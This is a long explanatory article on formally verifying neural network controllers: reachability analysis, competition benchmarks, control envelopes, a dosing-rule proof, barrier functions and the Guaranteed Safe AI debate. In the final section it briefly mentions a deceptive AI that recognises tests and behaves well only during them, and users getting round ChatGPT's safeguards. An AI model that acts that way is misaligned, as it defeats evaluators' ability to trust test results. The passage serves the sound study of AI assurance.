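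*Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) sets out the proof, which works by induction. The first box contains every possible starting state. If the box at one step contains every state the car could be in, so does the next box, because the program has allowed for every command and every combination of distance and speed. If no box touches an unsafe state, no trajectory does. When a box touches one, the program must usually return "unknown", because the box may include states that no real trajectory visits.

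The model also advances in half-second steps and assumes that the car keeps its speed for the whole of each step. At full braking, the modelled car therefore needs 30 metres to stop, while a continuously braking car needs 25. This error is on the safe side, but the same assumption would underestimate the distance covered by a car that is speeding up. Xie and Alanwar state that their own certificates are about the step-by-step equations. To extend them to continuous motion, a program would have to bound the discrepancy at every step and add it to the set.

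Every row of the table depends on an ordinary region guarantee, namely that b stays between 0.9 and 1 throughout the current box. A system model therefore gives the network verifier more work instead of replacing it. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, take this further. They combine the network π and the plant f into a single function,

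$$g(x) = f(x, \pi(x))$$

and hand g to a verifier built for neural networks. To the verifier, the multiplications and sines in the plant's equations are just more operations alongside the ReLUs, and it bounds them with straight lines in the same way. One step of the closed loop is then a region guarantee about g. Technically, the two approaches differ only in whether the plant's equations are part of the function that the verifier receives.

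### Why the sets grow

The boxes in the table get wider partly because different starts really do lead to different places. The program can also add width of its own, and this extra width compounds. Take a cruise controller that runs every half second and accelerates against any deviation e from the set speed, at a rate equal to the deviation:

$$e_{t+1} = e_t - 0.5\,e_t = 0.5\,e_t$$

The deviation halves at every step. Suppose a program bounds the controller and the plant separately, starting from deviations between −1 and 1 metre per second. The controller's correction lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the program computes a new deviation between −1.5 and 1.5. This range is too wide because it combines the highest speed with the correction for the lowest speed, which never happens. The computed range grows by half at each step. After ten steps, all real cars are within about a millimetre per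 second of the set speed, but the program can only bound the deviation at 58 metres per second, or about 208 kilometres per hour.

Xie and Alanwar measured this kind of growth on an oscillator whose damping depends on a smooth switch. They ran two programs that differed only in the type of polynomial they used to approximate the switch, which made one slightly less precise at each step. The less precise program's set was 2.7 times the size of the other's at step 17, 7.8 times at step 20 and 30 times at step 21. At step 22 it could no longer produce a set. The more precise program completed all 100 steps and proved the system safe.

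This makes better controllers harder to verify. Engineers usually prefer a controller to run more often, because it then reacts to newer measurements, but each run adds another step to the proof, and each step adds error. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) cites earlier work on an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera, where raising the control frequency shrank the set of positions that researchers could prove safe. The paper's own method replaces the network with linear formulas, one for each small region of states, with an error margin wide enough to cover the network's true output. It then analyses the motion continuously instead of step by step.

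The more common remedy is to keep formulas instead of numbers. In the cruise example, a program that records the correction as −0.5e can add it to e and get exactly 0.5e, just as the verifier cancelled x₁ in the two-input network. Researchers call this symbolic reachability, and they call the version that keeps only boxes concrete reachability. Symbolic reachability has to handle many steps at once, each with its own copy of the network. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) shows that an exact description of the reachable set grows in proportion to the number of unstable ReLUs over all steps. Its method limits that number, which gives a looser set. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) treats the choice between concrete and symbolic reachability as a setting, which ranges from one step at a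 time to the whole horizon in a single calculation.

For these reasons, most closed-loop proofs cover a fixed period. The braking proof is an exception, since it ends when the car stops. A cruise controller has no such endpoint, and a five-second proof does not cover what happens afterward. To remove the time limit, researchers have to find a set of states that the system never leaves, which takes a different kind of argument.

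### The state of the art in 2026

The best public evidence on what these methods can handle comes from an annual competition for verifying neural networks that control physical systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the eighth edition, in which four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) attempted 12 benchmarks on identical hardware. Each benchmark has equations for the physical system, a trained network, a set of starting states and a requirement.

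In one benchmark, similar to the braking car example, a car with a neural cruise controller follows another car at about 30 metres per second, 79 to 100 metres behind it, when the car in front starts to brake. For the next five seconds, the following car must keep a gap of at least 10 metres plus the distance it travels in 1.4 seconds. All four tools proved that it does, in between 0.1 and 3.2 seconds. The proof covers every starting gap and speed in the stated ranges, but only one manoeuvre by the car in front.

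The tools' results differ more on harder benchmarks. The table below lists some of these benchmarks, with the competition results from Sasaki and colleagues. The last column gives the results of CLIPPER, a newer program that Akinwande and colleagues tested on discrete-time versions of the same problems. Because the problem versions and the hardware differed, the times in the last two columns are only roughly comparable.

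| Benchmark | Plant variables | Hidden layers of the network | Horizon | Competition, 2026 | CLIPPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 neurons | 5 s, 50 steps | all four tools, 0.1 to 3.2 s | 0.5 s |
| Unicycle (a simple car) | 4 | 1 × 500 | 10 s, 50 steps | three tools, 7 to 11 s | 79 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, standard training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s, 30 steps | CORA 412 s, CROWN-Reach 135 s | 865 s |
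| Same robot, robust training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s, 30 steps | all four tools, 2 to 33 s | 106 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 5 s, 50 steps | CORA 33 s, CROWN-Reach 58 min | no proof |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 s, 40 steps | no proof | no proof |

Tools now routinely verify small plants over short periods. Verifying a plant with twelve variables, such as the quadrotor benchmark, is possible but difficult. CROWN-Reach split the set of starting states into 1,024 pieces to verify the quadrotor, and JuliaReach could verify it only for a starting set a hundred times narrower in each dimension.

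No tool verified the docking benchmark, although it has only four variables and simple dynamics. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failure to its requirement, a speed limit that rises with the distance to the other spacecraft. Speed and distance are both square roots of sums of squares, so the requirement is non-linear in the plant's variables. CORA's simulations of the docking looked stable, but its computed set "explodes over time". The tools also failed to verify the original version of a benchmark in which a controller balances a pole on a cart. The controller runs every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times over the ten-second horizon. CORA found a proof after the starting set was shrunk to 40 per cent of its width in each of four dimensions, which leaves under 3 per cent of its volume.

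All the networks are tiny, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, and Sasaki and colleagues note that verifiers can handle larger networks in isolation. Progress is also slow. The organisers reused the previous year's benchmarks, and the returning tools proved and disproved essentially the same ones, although JuliaReach became several times faster on some.

The two robot rows offer some support for region guarantees. The networks have the same architecture, but the second was trained on whole sets of inputs instead of single points, so that small changes in the input would have little effect on the output. CORA needed 412 seconds for the first network and 2.3 seconds for the second. Good behaviour over small input regions makes the closed-loop proof far easier but cannot replace it.

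Another benchmark repeats the argument of the two roads as an experiment. A network has to bring a pendulum into a safe range of angles within half a second and keep it there for another half second. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved that it does. The fourth tool, immrax, showed that it does not, because immrax models the network as adjusting its torque continuously instead of every 0.05 seconds. Akinwande and colleagues also found the requirement false after they replaced the continuous motion with discrete steps. The network's weights were the same each time, which confirms that safety is a property of the whole control loop. But system models need care, because here a modelling choice that looks like a technicality reversed the verdict.

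### Two newer methods

Errors build up along the horizon, so one way to limit them is to shorten the path. In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) do this by combining forward and backward analysis. Their program computes the sets of states the system can reach from its starting states, and separately works backwards from the unsafe states to find every state that could lead to them within a few steps. If the forward sets contain no unsafe states and the last one doesn't overlap the backward set, the system is safe for the whole horizon. To prove that the system reaches a goal, the program instead needs a backward set containing only states from which the system is certain to get there, so it computes a set that may be too small but not too large.

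Backward steps take a lot of computation, so FABRIC uses few of them. On the unicycle benchmark it took 47 steps forward and 3 back. With a network of 1,000 neurons, the older forward method needed 2,928 seconds to prove both that the car reaches its goal and that it avoids the unsafe area. FABRIC needed 385 seconds for the first proof and 409 for the second, making it 3.7 times as fast in total. On an easier problem with four plant variables and 20 steps, FABRIC was slower, taking 6 to 17 seconds per proof, while the forward method took 2 to 3 seconds for both. On a six-variable model of a rotating aircraft, with 128 neurons in each of the network's three layers, FABRIC proved the avoidance property in 4,182 seconds, against 7,223 for the forward method, but needed 10,659 for the goal. These aircraft proofs covered only ten steps, or one second of flight.

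CLIPPER applies branch and bound to the loop. It lays out the entire horizon as one calculation, with a copy of the network and the plant's equations for every step, and bounds it with linear relaxation. It can split the state at an intermediate time as well as the input region and unstable ReLUs, for example by whether the speed at step 15 is above or below some value. With the same number of splits, this gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting states.

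Eight of the 12 benchmark instances had true requirements, and CLIPPER proved six of them. It could also compute the reachable sets for the four instances with false requirements. On the instances they supported, two older solvers that also analyse the network and the plant jointly took between 3.5 and 1,000 times as long. For the unicycle, CLIPPER took 79 seconds, while the older solvers took about 66 minutes and four and a half hours. CLIPPER ran on a single workstation with a consumer graphics card.

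CLIPPER chooses each split by estimating which one will tighten the bounds most, and it never chose to split a neuron in any of these benchmarks. Akinwande and colleagues explain that most of the error came from approximating the plant. Only seven of the unicycle network's 500 neurons were unstable in the first pass. For small controllers, the physics is therefore the harder part of the proof, and a faster network verifier would help little, though this could change with larger networks.

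They also tried CLIPPER on an emergency braking system that uses a camera to avoid hitting a stopped obstacle, with an image generator in place of the camera. Cai, Fan and Bak had divided all distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second into 10,000 cells, and could not determine whether 3,868 of them were safe. CLIPPER proved that 1,116 of these were. In 1,105 of those, the car would coast to a stop in time whatever the network did, because the network cannot command negative braking and drag slows the car at every step. The other 2,752 cells, where safety depends on how the network brakes, remain undecided.

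## Deriving the network's requirement from a system model

A closed-loop verifier has to work through the physics again whenever somebody retrains the network, and its answer usually covers only a few seconds. Engineers can instead work through the physics once, before they look at any particular network, to find an input-output property that makes every network with that property safe. After that, they only have to check the property. Daggitt and colleagues write the two halves of such a proof as

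$$\psi(N) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \forall f:\ \psi(f) \Rightarrow \Phi(W(S(f)))$$

N is the trained network, S is the software around it, W is a model of the physical world, and Φ is the requirement on the complete system. The property ψ connects the two halves. A network verifier proves the left half and doesn't need W to do so. A person, usually working with a proof assistant, proves the right half, which doesn't involve the network's weights.

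The rule for the car in a crosswind, |f(x) + 2x₀ − x₁| < 1.25, belongs to a proof of this kind, and a little algebra explains it. Let p be the car's distance from the middle of the road, v its sideways velocity and w the wind. At each step the wind changes by at most 1, and the sensor's reading x of the position is off by at most 0.25. The network adjusts the velocity after receiving the current and the previous reading:

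$$p_{t+1} = p_t + v_t + w_{t+1}, \qquad v_{t+1} = v_t + f(x_{t+1}, x_t)$$

Eliminating the velocity gives

$$p_{t+2} = 2p_{t+1} - p_t + f(x_{t+1}, x_t) + (w_{t+2} - w_{t+1})$$

If the network could output exactly p_t − 2p_{t+1}, the car's next distance from the middle would depend only on the latest change in the wind. But the network works from readings, whose errors contribute up to 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75. The rule permits a further deviation of just under 1.25, and the wind adds at most 1, so the car ends up less than 3 from the middle. Its next reading is then less than 3.25 from the middle, which is the range in which the rule applies, so the same argument works at every later step. States whose last two positions lie within 3 of the middle therefore form an invariant, a set that the system never leaves once inside.

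The wind speed cancels out, so the wind can become arbitrarily strong as long as it changes slowly. Daggitt and colleagues point out that a tool cannot prove this by following the car for a fixed number of steps.

### A rule for antibiotic doses

Sirman and colleagues apply the same idea to vancomycin, an antibiotic for severe infections. Too much can damage the kidneys, and too little can leave the infection untreated. Doctors often miss the target even when they monitor the drug in the blood, and Sirman and colleagues cite a hospital study that reported kidney damage from the drug in 31.7 per cent of patients. Their network takes a patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight as input, and outputs a dose every 12 hours. The requirement Φ is that the concentration never exceeds a limit, C_safe.

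Their system model treats the body as one well-mixed volume. After a dose D, the concentration rises while the body absorbs the drug and then falls as the body eliminates it:

$$C(D,t) = \frac{D\,k_a}{V_d\,(k_a-k_e)}\left(e^{-k_e t} - e^{-k_a t}\right)$$

The constants are the absorption rate k_a, the elimination rate k_e and the volume V_d. Doubling the dose doubles the whole curve, so the peak is always D times the peak K of a single unit. Setting the slope of the curve to zero gives the time of the peak, and from it K:

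$$t^* = \frac{\ln(k_a/k_e)}{k_a-k_e}, \qquad K = \frac{e^{-k_e t^*}}{V_d}$$

If the blood already contains a concentration c, a dose f(c) can add at most K f(c). The rule for the network follows directly:

$$c + K f(c) \le C_{\text{safe}}, \quad\text{or}\quad f(c) \le \frac{C_{\text{safe}} - c}{K}$$

Suppose the limit is 40, the current concentration is 25 and K is 2. The concentration may rise by at most 15, so the network may give at most 7.5 units. It may give less, for example if the fever has gone.

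Sirman and colleagues use induction to show that the rule, which limits a single dose, meets the requirement for any number of doses. Suppose the concentration has stayed within the limit until the next dose, when its value is c. The drug from earlier doses can only decline after that, so it contributes at most c, and the new dose contributes at most K f(c). By the rule, the sum is at most C_safe until the following dose, when the same argument applies with a new value of c.

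The step "can only decline" is false if the body is still absorbing an earlier dose. For example, if a patient absorbs the drug at a rate of 1 per hour and eliminates it at 0.1 per hour, a dose peaks after about 2.6 hours. If this patient starts at 25 and receives the permitted 7.5 units, the concentration half an hour later is only about 31, because most of the drug is still in the gut. The rule would then allow another 4.4 units, and the two doses together would raise the concentration to about 43. The theorem therefore requires doses to be at least t* apart, which a 12-hour interval easily satisfies for this patient.

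The spacing condition compensates for the network not receiving the amount of drug in the gut, which is part of the patient's state. Waiting until the peak has passed guarantees that the drug left in the gut can no longer raise the concentration.

### Two programs for two kinds of proof

Sirman and colleagues check the rule on the network with the verifier Marabou, which accepts only linear constraints on a network's inputs and outputs. It cannot handle the exponentials in the dose curve or an unlimited number of doses. Once K has a numerical value, the rule is linear in c and f(c), so Marabou can check it.

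A person writes the rest of the proof, including the dose curve, the peak and the induction, in the formal language of Rocq, a proof assistant that checks every step. In this proof, f stands for any function that obeys the rule and never gives a negative dose, and the constants k_a, k_e and V_d remain symbols. The same proof therefore applies to other networks and other patients, and only Marabou has to run again.

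Putting the network itself into a proof assistant would remove the need for two programs, but Daggitt and colleagues report that earlier attempts scaled badly and supported only three types of operation. Their solution is Vehicle, a specification language in which an engineer writes ψ once. Vehicle translates ψ into queries for Marabou and a statement for Rocq, which removes the risk of miscopying it from one program to the other. It also stores a hash of the verified network's file so that any later change to the file can be detected.

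Marabou has to cover a large region that contains every concentration from 0 to C_safe, temperatures from 36.5 to 40 °C, white blood cell counts from 7,500 to 20,000 per microlitre, ages from 18 to 89 and weights from 50 to 100 kilograms. The induction needs this because a patient may reach any concentration up to C_safe. Certificates for small balls around patients in the training data would leave gaps, and a treatment that passed through a gap would have no guarantee from then on.

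The exported network cannot meet the rule at a concentration of exactly C_safe, because the rule permits no dose there and the network always outputs slightly more than zero. Sirman and colleagues therefore split the region at 99 per cent of the limit, which is 39.6 for a limit of 40. Below that line the network must meet the rule, and above it the output must be smaller than a tiny value ε, which counts as no dose. The proof thus adds a small requirement that the equipment around the network ignore doses below ε.

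### How far the dosing proof reaches

Sirman and colleagues trained the network, which has two hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons, on data from a simulation of 50 patients over 24 days, in which a simple hand-written policy chose the doses. They report that the network satisfies the rule, and that the system is therefore safe for any number of doses, but they give no run times. They did not evaluate how well the network treats patients, since they built it only to demonstrate the method. The proof covers overdosing but not whether patients recover, so a network that never gives any drug would also pass the check.

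Rocq accepts Marabou's result as an axiom. A bug in Marabou or in Vehicle's translation could therefore make the combined theorem false even if every step inside Rocq is correct. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues have worked on checking Marabou's proofs independently, which would remove part of this risk.

The system model greatly simplifies the patient. It describes a drug that the patient swallows, but the reference database DrugBank lists oral vancomycin for gut infections and intravenous vancomycin for infections of the blood, bones and lungs. Sirman and colleagues acknowledge that more accurate models divide the body into several compartments. Their simulator adjusts the volume V_d for a patient's age and weight, but the verified rule keeps V_d fixed so that the rule stays linear.

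The theorem also leaves out measurement error and the lasting effect of any drug in the blood at the start, though both would be easy to add. It assumes that the network receives the exact concentration, but if the measurement could be wrong by up to 2, the rule would have to reserve that margin, and the largest permitted dose in the example would fall from 7.5 to (40 − 25 − 2)/2 = 6.5. The formal sum counts only the drug that the controller has given, so any drug present at the start affects the first dose and then disappears from the calculation. An extra term that declines over time would account for it and fit into the same induction.

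### Control envelopes

The dosing rule is a single upper limit, but a driver often has several safe choices, and whether an action is safe depends on what the car can still do afterwards. Control engineers handle this with a control envelope, a rule for which actions are permitted in each state, together with a proof that following the rule keeps the system safe. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) presents VerSAILLE, a method for turning a control envelope into a specification for a network.

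Their running example is a cruise controller. A car follows another that drives at a constant speed. The gap between them is d, the following car closes it at speed v, its strongest braking is B, and the controller makes a new decision at least every T seconds. For a car that is closing the gap, the invariant consists of the states in which the gap is at least as long as the distance the car needs to stop closing it:

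$$d > 0, \qquad v^2 \le 2Bd$$

The envelope always permits full braking. It permits another acceleration a only if the car would still have room to brake at the next decision:

$$(v + aT)^2 < 2B\left(d - vT - \tfrac{1}{2}aT^2\right)$$

Another condition deals with cars that stop closing the gap before the T seconds are over. Teuber and colleagues proved the envelope safe in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for programs that control continuously moving systems, so the proof also covers the motion between decisions without dividing it into steps.

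From the proved envelope, a program called ModelPlex derives a monitor formula. Given a state and an action, the formula is true only if the envelope permits that action. Engineers can use such a formula to supervise a controller while it runs. VerSAILLE uses it before deployment, as the postcondition of a region guarantee whose precondition is the invariant:

$$\forall x:\ \mathrm{Inv}(x) \Rightarrow \mathrm{Mon}(x, f(x))$$

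Teuber and colleagues prove that if a sound verifier establishes this for a network f, the envelope's safety guarantee also holds for the system controlled by f, for unlimited time. The proof is again by induction. The car starts inside the invariant, the network outputs an action that the envelope permits, and the envelope's proof shows that after such an action the car will still be inside the invariant at the next decision.

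Daggitt and colleagues object that people still have to join the two proofs by hand, because one is in a proof assistant for differential dynamic logic and the other comes from a network verifier. Teuber and colleagues object that Vehicle accepted only linear properties, which few physical systems have. The dosing rule happened to be linear, but the cruise-control rule contains v² and squares the network's output, so the usual network verifiers cannot accept it.

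To check this requirement, Teuber and colleagues built a sound and complete tool that encloses each curved constraint between straight pieces and gives the resulting linear problems to an ordinary verifier. Some of the counterexamples the verifier returns exist only because of the approximation, so the tool tests each one against the original formula. A ReLU network is linear in a small enough region, so this test involves only the network's inputs (two for the cruise controller) and none of its neurons.

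### A cruise controller that failed and one that passed

Teuber and colleagues trained a cruise controller with four layers of 64 neurons by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards in simulation. They set B to 100 and T to 0.1, without stating units. At a gap of 5 and a closing speed of 25, a car braking fully needs a distance of 25²/200, or about 3.1, to stop closing the gap, so it is still inside the invariant. If it keeps its speed until the next decision, the gap shrinks to 2.5, which is too short even for full braking. By the formula above, the car has to brake at more than about 21.6. Around this state, the trained network made a wrong decision that led to a crash.

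The tool found all such regions, about 3 per cent of the network's inputs, in 87 seconds at its fastest setting. Six general-purpose solvers failed on the same problem, three of them after running for 12 hours.

Teuber and colleagues then trained the network further, starting about 13 per cent of the simulated drives in the regions where it had failed. After two rounds, the network satisfied the monitor formula everywhere except at gaps below 0.08 and low relative speeds, where a separate emergency brake could take over. Proving this took 124 seconds. The guarantee holds for a trip of any length, as long as the gap and the speed stay within the ranges they checked (up to 100 for the gap).

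They also gave the original cruise problem to four closed-loop tools, restricted to 0.009 per cent of the states. Only one tool proved anything, and it took 711 seconds to prove that the car was safe for 0.1 seconds. Newer tools do better, but their cruise-control proofs in the 2026 competition covered only five seconds of driving. VerSAILLE avoids the error that accumulates in closed-loop reachability because the network verifier examines only one decision.

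The derived rule can expose faults that simulation misses. In another experiment, Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer an airship around obstacles in gusty wind, and it completed a test of 30,000 time steps without a crash. The verifier still found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space, because the airship was vulnerable to particular sequences of gusts. The simulation's random wind almost never produced those sequences, but the envelope had to include them.

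VerSAILLE's theorem guarantees that a network is safe if it obeys the envelope. A network that violates the envelope may also be safe, because an envelope can be stricter than necessary. For example, the monitor formula would reject a car that brakes late in one state even if it always brakes hard enough in the next. Seshia and colleagues similarly complain that rules for components reject safe networks, but the problem is milder here because the envelope comes from the physics of the whole system. Engineers can therefore see how much freedom they have given up and try to prove a more permissive envelope.

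### Contracts between components

The crosswind, dosing and cruise-control proofs all look circular at first, because the network satisfies its rule only while the system is inside the invariant, and the system stays inside only while the network satisfies its rule. Software engineers have long handled such dependencies with assume-guarantee reasoning, which gives every component a contract like the one between a network and its machine.

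Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) describe the simplest version in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*. If a component M₁ has property P whenever an assumption A holds, and the rest of the system, M₂, makes A hold, then the two together have property P. When each component relies on the other, the proof also needs an induction, often over time. Each may then rely only on what the other has done up to that point, so the proof isn't circular. In the dosing proof, the network relies on earlier doses having kept the concentration within the limit.

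Contracts also help when the components are very different. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider a car that must stop within three seconds whenever the traffic light is red. Their first contract requires the brakes and vehicle to stop the car within three seconds of receiving the signal "red". Their second requires the camera network to classify a red light as "red". Engineers can prove the first with a model of the car and tools made for physical systems, and check the second with a network verifier.

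The second contract is much harder to state than a dosing rule, because nobody can write down the set of all images of red lights. Păsăreanu and colleagues instead use regions that *DeepSafe* derives from groups of similar training images. The proof about the car holds only for images inside a verified region. They call this evidence conditional and propose guards that detect images outside these regions while the car is driving and trigger a fail-safe action.

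The logic of the contracts is equally valid in both applications, but the dosing network's assumptions cover every concentration that the model allows, while the camera network's may cover few of the images that the camera captures on the road. In that case, safety depends mostly on the guard and the fail-safe action.

### Lyapunov and barrier functions

A short calculation was enough to find the invariant for the car and the patient. For an aircraft or a walking robot with a dozen state variables, control engineers often look for a function that measures how far the system is from an unsafe state, then prove that its value changes in the right direction as the system runs.

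A Lyapunov function V is zero at the state where the system should settle and positive everywhere else. If V falls at every step, the system moves towards that state and cannot get out of any region of the form V < ρ. Li and colleagues use the condition

$$V(g(x)) \le (1-\kappa)\,V(x)$$

where g is one step of the network and the plant together, and κ is a number between 0 and 1. Take the cruise controller from the discussion of growing sets, which halves any deviation e from the set speed at every step. With V = e², the next value is 0.25e², so the condition holds with κ = 0.75. A deviation that starts within 1 metre per second therefore stays within 1 forever. The Lyapunov proof examines a single step, so no error can accumulate as it did with the interval method.

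The condition also extends to disturbances. Suppose gusts can change the speed by up to 0.1 at each step. With V = |e|, the next value is at most 0.5V + 0.1. If V starts at or below a bound b of at least 0.2, it stays at or below b, because 0.5b + 0.1 is then no more than b. Li and colleagues prove a general version, in which the largest disturbance divided by κ must not exceed ρ.

Li and colleagues use a verifier, α,β-CROWN, that accepts only boxes as input regions, while a set such as V < ρ is usually rounded. Trying to prove that V falls throughout a surrounding box would often fail, because the corners lie outside the set and the controller may behave badly there. They use the verifier to prove that, for every x in the box, either V(x) ≥ ρ, or V falls and the next state is still in the box. States in the corners satisfy the first condition, so nothing more has to be proved about them.

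A barrier function h serves the same purpose when the system has to avoid something rather than settle somewhere. It is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside. For a system that moves continuously, the condition is

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

for some positive α, wherever h is zero or positive. The system may approach the boundary, but more and more slowly, and it may not cross.

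The car that brakes for an obstacle shows what this requires of a network. Let h be the distance left over after full braking, d − v²/(2B). If the network commands a deceleration b, h changes at the rate −v(1 − b/B), and the condition becomes

$$b \ \ge\ B\left(1 - \frac{\alpha h}{v}\right)$$

With B = 8, α = 0.5 and a speed of 20 metres per second, the network must brake at 3 metres per second squared or more when the obstacle is 50 metres away, at 7 or more when it is 30 metres away, and at the full 8 when it is 25 metres away, which leaves no margin. This requirement is an input-output property of the network alone, derived from the car's equations. Unlike the fixed requirement of 4 metres per second squared, it rises as the danger grows.

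Li and colleagues usually keep the plant's equations inside the function they verify instead of deriving a separate rule for the network. This approach rejects fewer safe networks, but the verifier has to handle the plant as well, and any change to the plant's equations requires a new run. They also describe a test that engineers can run before they have a network, which checks whether every safe state has at least one available action that satisfies the barrier condition. The car passes this test because full braking always satisfies the condition.

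For complicated systems, researchers often train V as a second neural network alongside the controller. One method searches for states that violate the condition and adds them to the training data. Another trains directly on the bounds the verifier computes. For a simulated drone that moves in two dimensions, Li and colleagues report that the second method produced a model that was five times faster to verify. The learned V doesn't have to be trusted, because the verifier checks the condition however V was produced.

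### When the method works

The method depends on having few state variables. The crosswind rule uses two and the dosing rule one, although the dosing network has five inputs. In Teuber and colleagues' tool, the worst-case time for testing a counterexample grows doubly exponentially with the number of inputs, so even a few more can make the calculation infeasible. The largest network they had verified had 270 ReLUs. They note that verifiers for local robustness sometimes handle hundreds of thousands, but only in tiny regions.

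The network must also receive those variables, or measurements of them with a known maximum error. An invariant about distance and speed does not translate directly into a requirement on a network whose inputs are pixels. Engineers would also need a guarantee that some other component estimates distance from the pixels with bounded error, and that component may itself be a neural network.

Deriving a rule also requires that somebody has already found an invariant and an envelope. Teuber and colleagues can reuse ones that control engineers have proved, and such a proof existed for aircraft collision avoidance. Sirman and colleagues had to construct theirs, and warn that this takes considerable time and that not every system has a suitable linear rule. Where no envelope exists, engineers can search for a barrier function, but failing to find one does not show that the system is unsafe.

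The verified region then has to contain the whole invariant. The first cruise controller was right on about 97 per cent of its inputs, but the car still crashed because it could reach states in the remaining 3 per cent. A proof by induction fails if even one reachable state is missing, so a high share of verified test points cannot replace the proof.

Finally, the model of the plant has to be right, but only in certain respects. The dosing proof needs two facts about the concentration curve, not its exact shape: one unit of the drug raises the concentration by at most K, and earlier doses have stopped raising it by the time the next one arrives. Many errors in the model would leave both facts true, but kidney failure would not. If the patient in the earlier example stopped eliminating the drug, K would rise from 2 to about 2.6, and the permitted dose of 7.5 units would take the concentration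 from 25 to about 44. An engineer could use 2.6 from the start and allow only 5.8 units, but they would also have to recheck the spacing of the doses, because slower elimination delays the peak. Too much vancomycin can cause this kind of kidney damage, and the verifier would still confirm that the network satisfies the old rule.

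## Whether a model of the real world can be accurate enough for a proof

The dosing proof relies on only two assumptions about the patient, and kidney failure can make them false. A proof about an AI system that runs a power grid or designs medicines would need many more assumptions, most of them about quantities that are harder to measure than a drug concentration. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) still calls for such proofs. It makes the most ambitious case for system models, because it extends the demand for them from small controllers to AI systems that may become more capable than people.

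### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues build a guarantee from three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. It is a system model that covers everything the safety requirement refers to, including people where necessary. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that holds if the world model is right.

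A verifier needs a world model because the requirement concerns outcomes. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without one, a verifier can check only how outputs relate to inputs.

With a world model, the verifier may not need to examine the AI's network, because it can check each output, such as a plan or a command, before the output takes effect. For the braking car, a program could calculate every half second whether the commanded deceleration leaves enough room to stop. That takes one line of arithmetic, however many weights the network has. A region guarantee covers every input in the region in advance, so its verifier has to work through the whole network.

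Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. These are the grades for world models:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people can test against models from the scientific literature |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
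| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None; the specification has to hold in every possible world |

Specifications range from level 0, no specification, to level 7, which would encode everything that humans might want in every context. Hand-written rules for limited properties, such as keeping a safe distance, are at level 3. Verifiers range from level 0 to level 10, with ad hoc testing at level 1, a sound bound on the probability of failure at level 9, and a proof short enough for people to read at level 10. Dalrymple and colleagues consider verifier level 8 the minimum for a strong guarantee. At that level, a program can stop after a finite time and report how much it has left uncovered. A single system can mix levels, for instance by using a stricter model of its sensors than of the people around it.

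A region guarantee is a theorem about f that doesn't mention the world, so it is true in every possible world, as level 5 of this scale requires. But for the same reason, its specification covers only the network's output.

Dalrymple and colleagues think that weaker assurance is inadequate for advanced AI mainly because test results may not carry over to new conditions. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver intervening, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, but only while conditions stay the same. Other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to such cars. Powerful AI makes the problem worse, because its use creates new situations, and a deceptive system might recognise a test and behave well only during the test. Attackers also look for what testers missed. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its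 safeguards within a day of its release.

They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, whereas a better theory of civil engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. This is a good argument for having a theory of the system, but a weaker one for formal proof, because bridge engineers mostly did without it.

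### Missing rules and missing data

Andrew Dickson, one of the main critics of the proposal, objects that nobody can build such models for the threats that matter most. Dickson thinks physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules from which a program could deduce what will happen to a human body. Even with the rules, the program would need detailed data about the body's starting state. Dickson argues that predicting precisely what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the virus and the whole body for years. One of the most advanced cell simulations of 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a deliberately minimal cell.

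Dickson also discusses the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Its engineers used formal verification to show that the program would run as designed. They did not prove that the rover would land safely, or even that the computer's transistors would work.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the original paper, argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is correct whether the temperature is 20 or 49. A proof needs a sound over-approximation, which is a model that includes everything the real system can do and possibly more. The starting data can therefore be a range instead of exact values. An engineer can assume only that the brakes can always slow the car by at least 3 metres per second squared, without modelling how rubber grips wet asphalt.

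This meets the demand for complete rules, but more cautious assumptions restrict what the system can do. A car that must be able to stop within 50 metres may drive at up to √(2 × 8 × 50), or about 28 metres per second, if its braking is guaranteed to be at least 8 metres per second squared. The limit falls to about 17 metres per second if the guarantee is only 3, and to 10 if it is only 1. Dalrymple and colleagues would model people just as cautiously, as a set of possible behaviours, all of which the verifier must allow for. If that set is wide enough, every design fails, as Seshia and colleagues warned about traffic.

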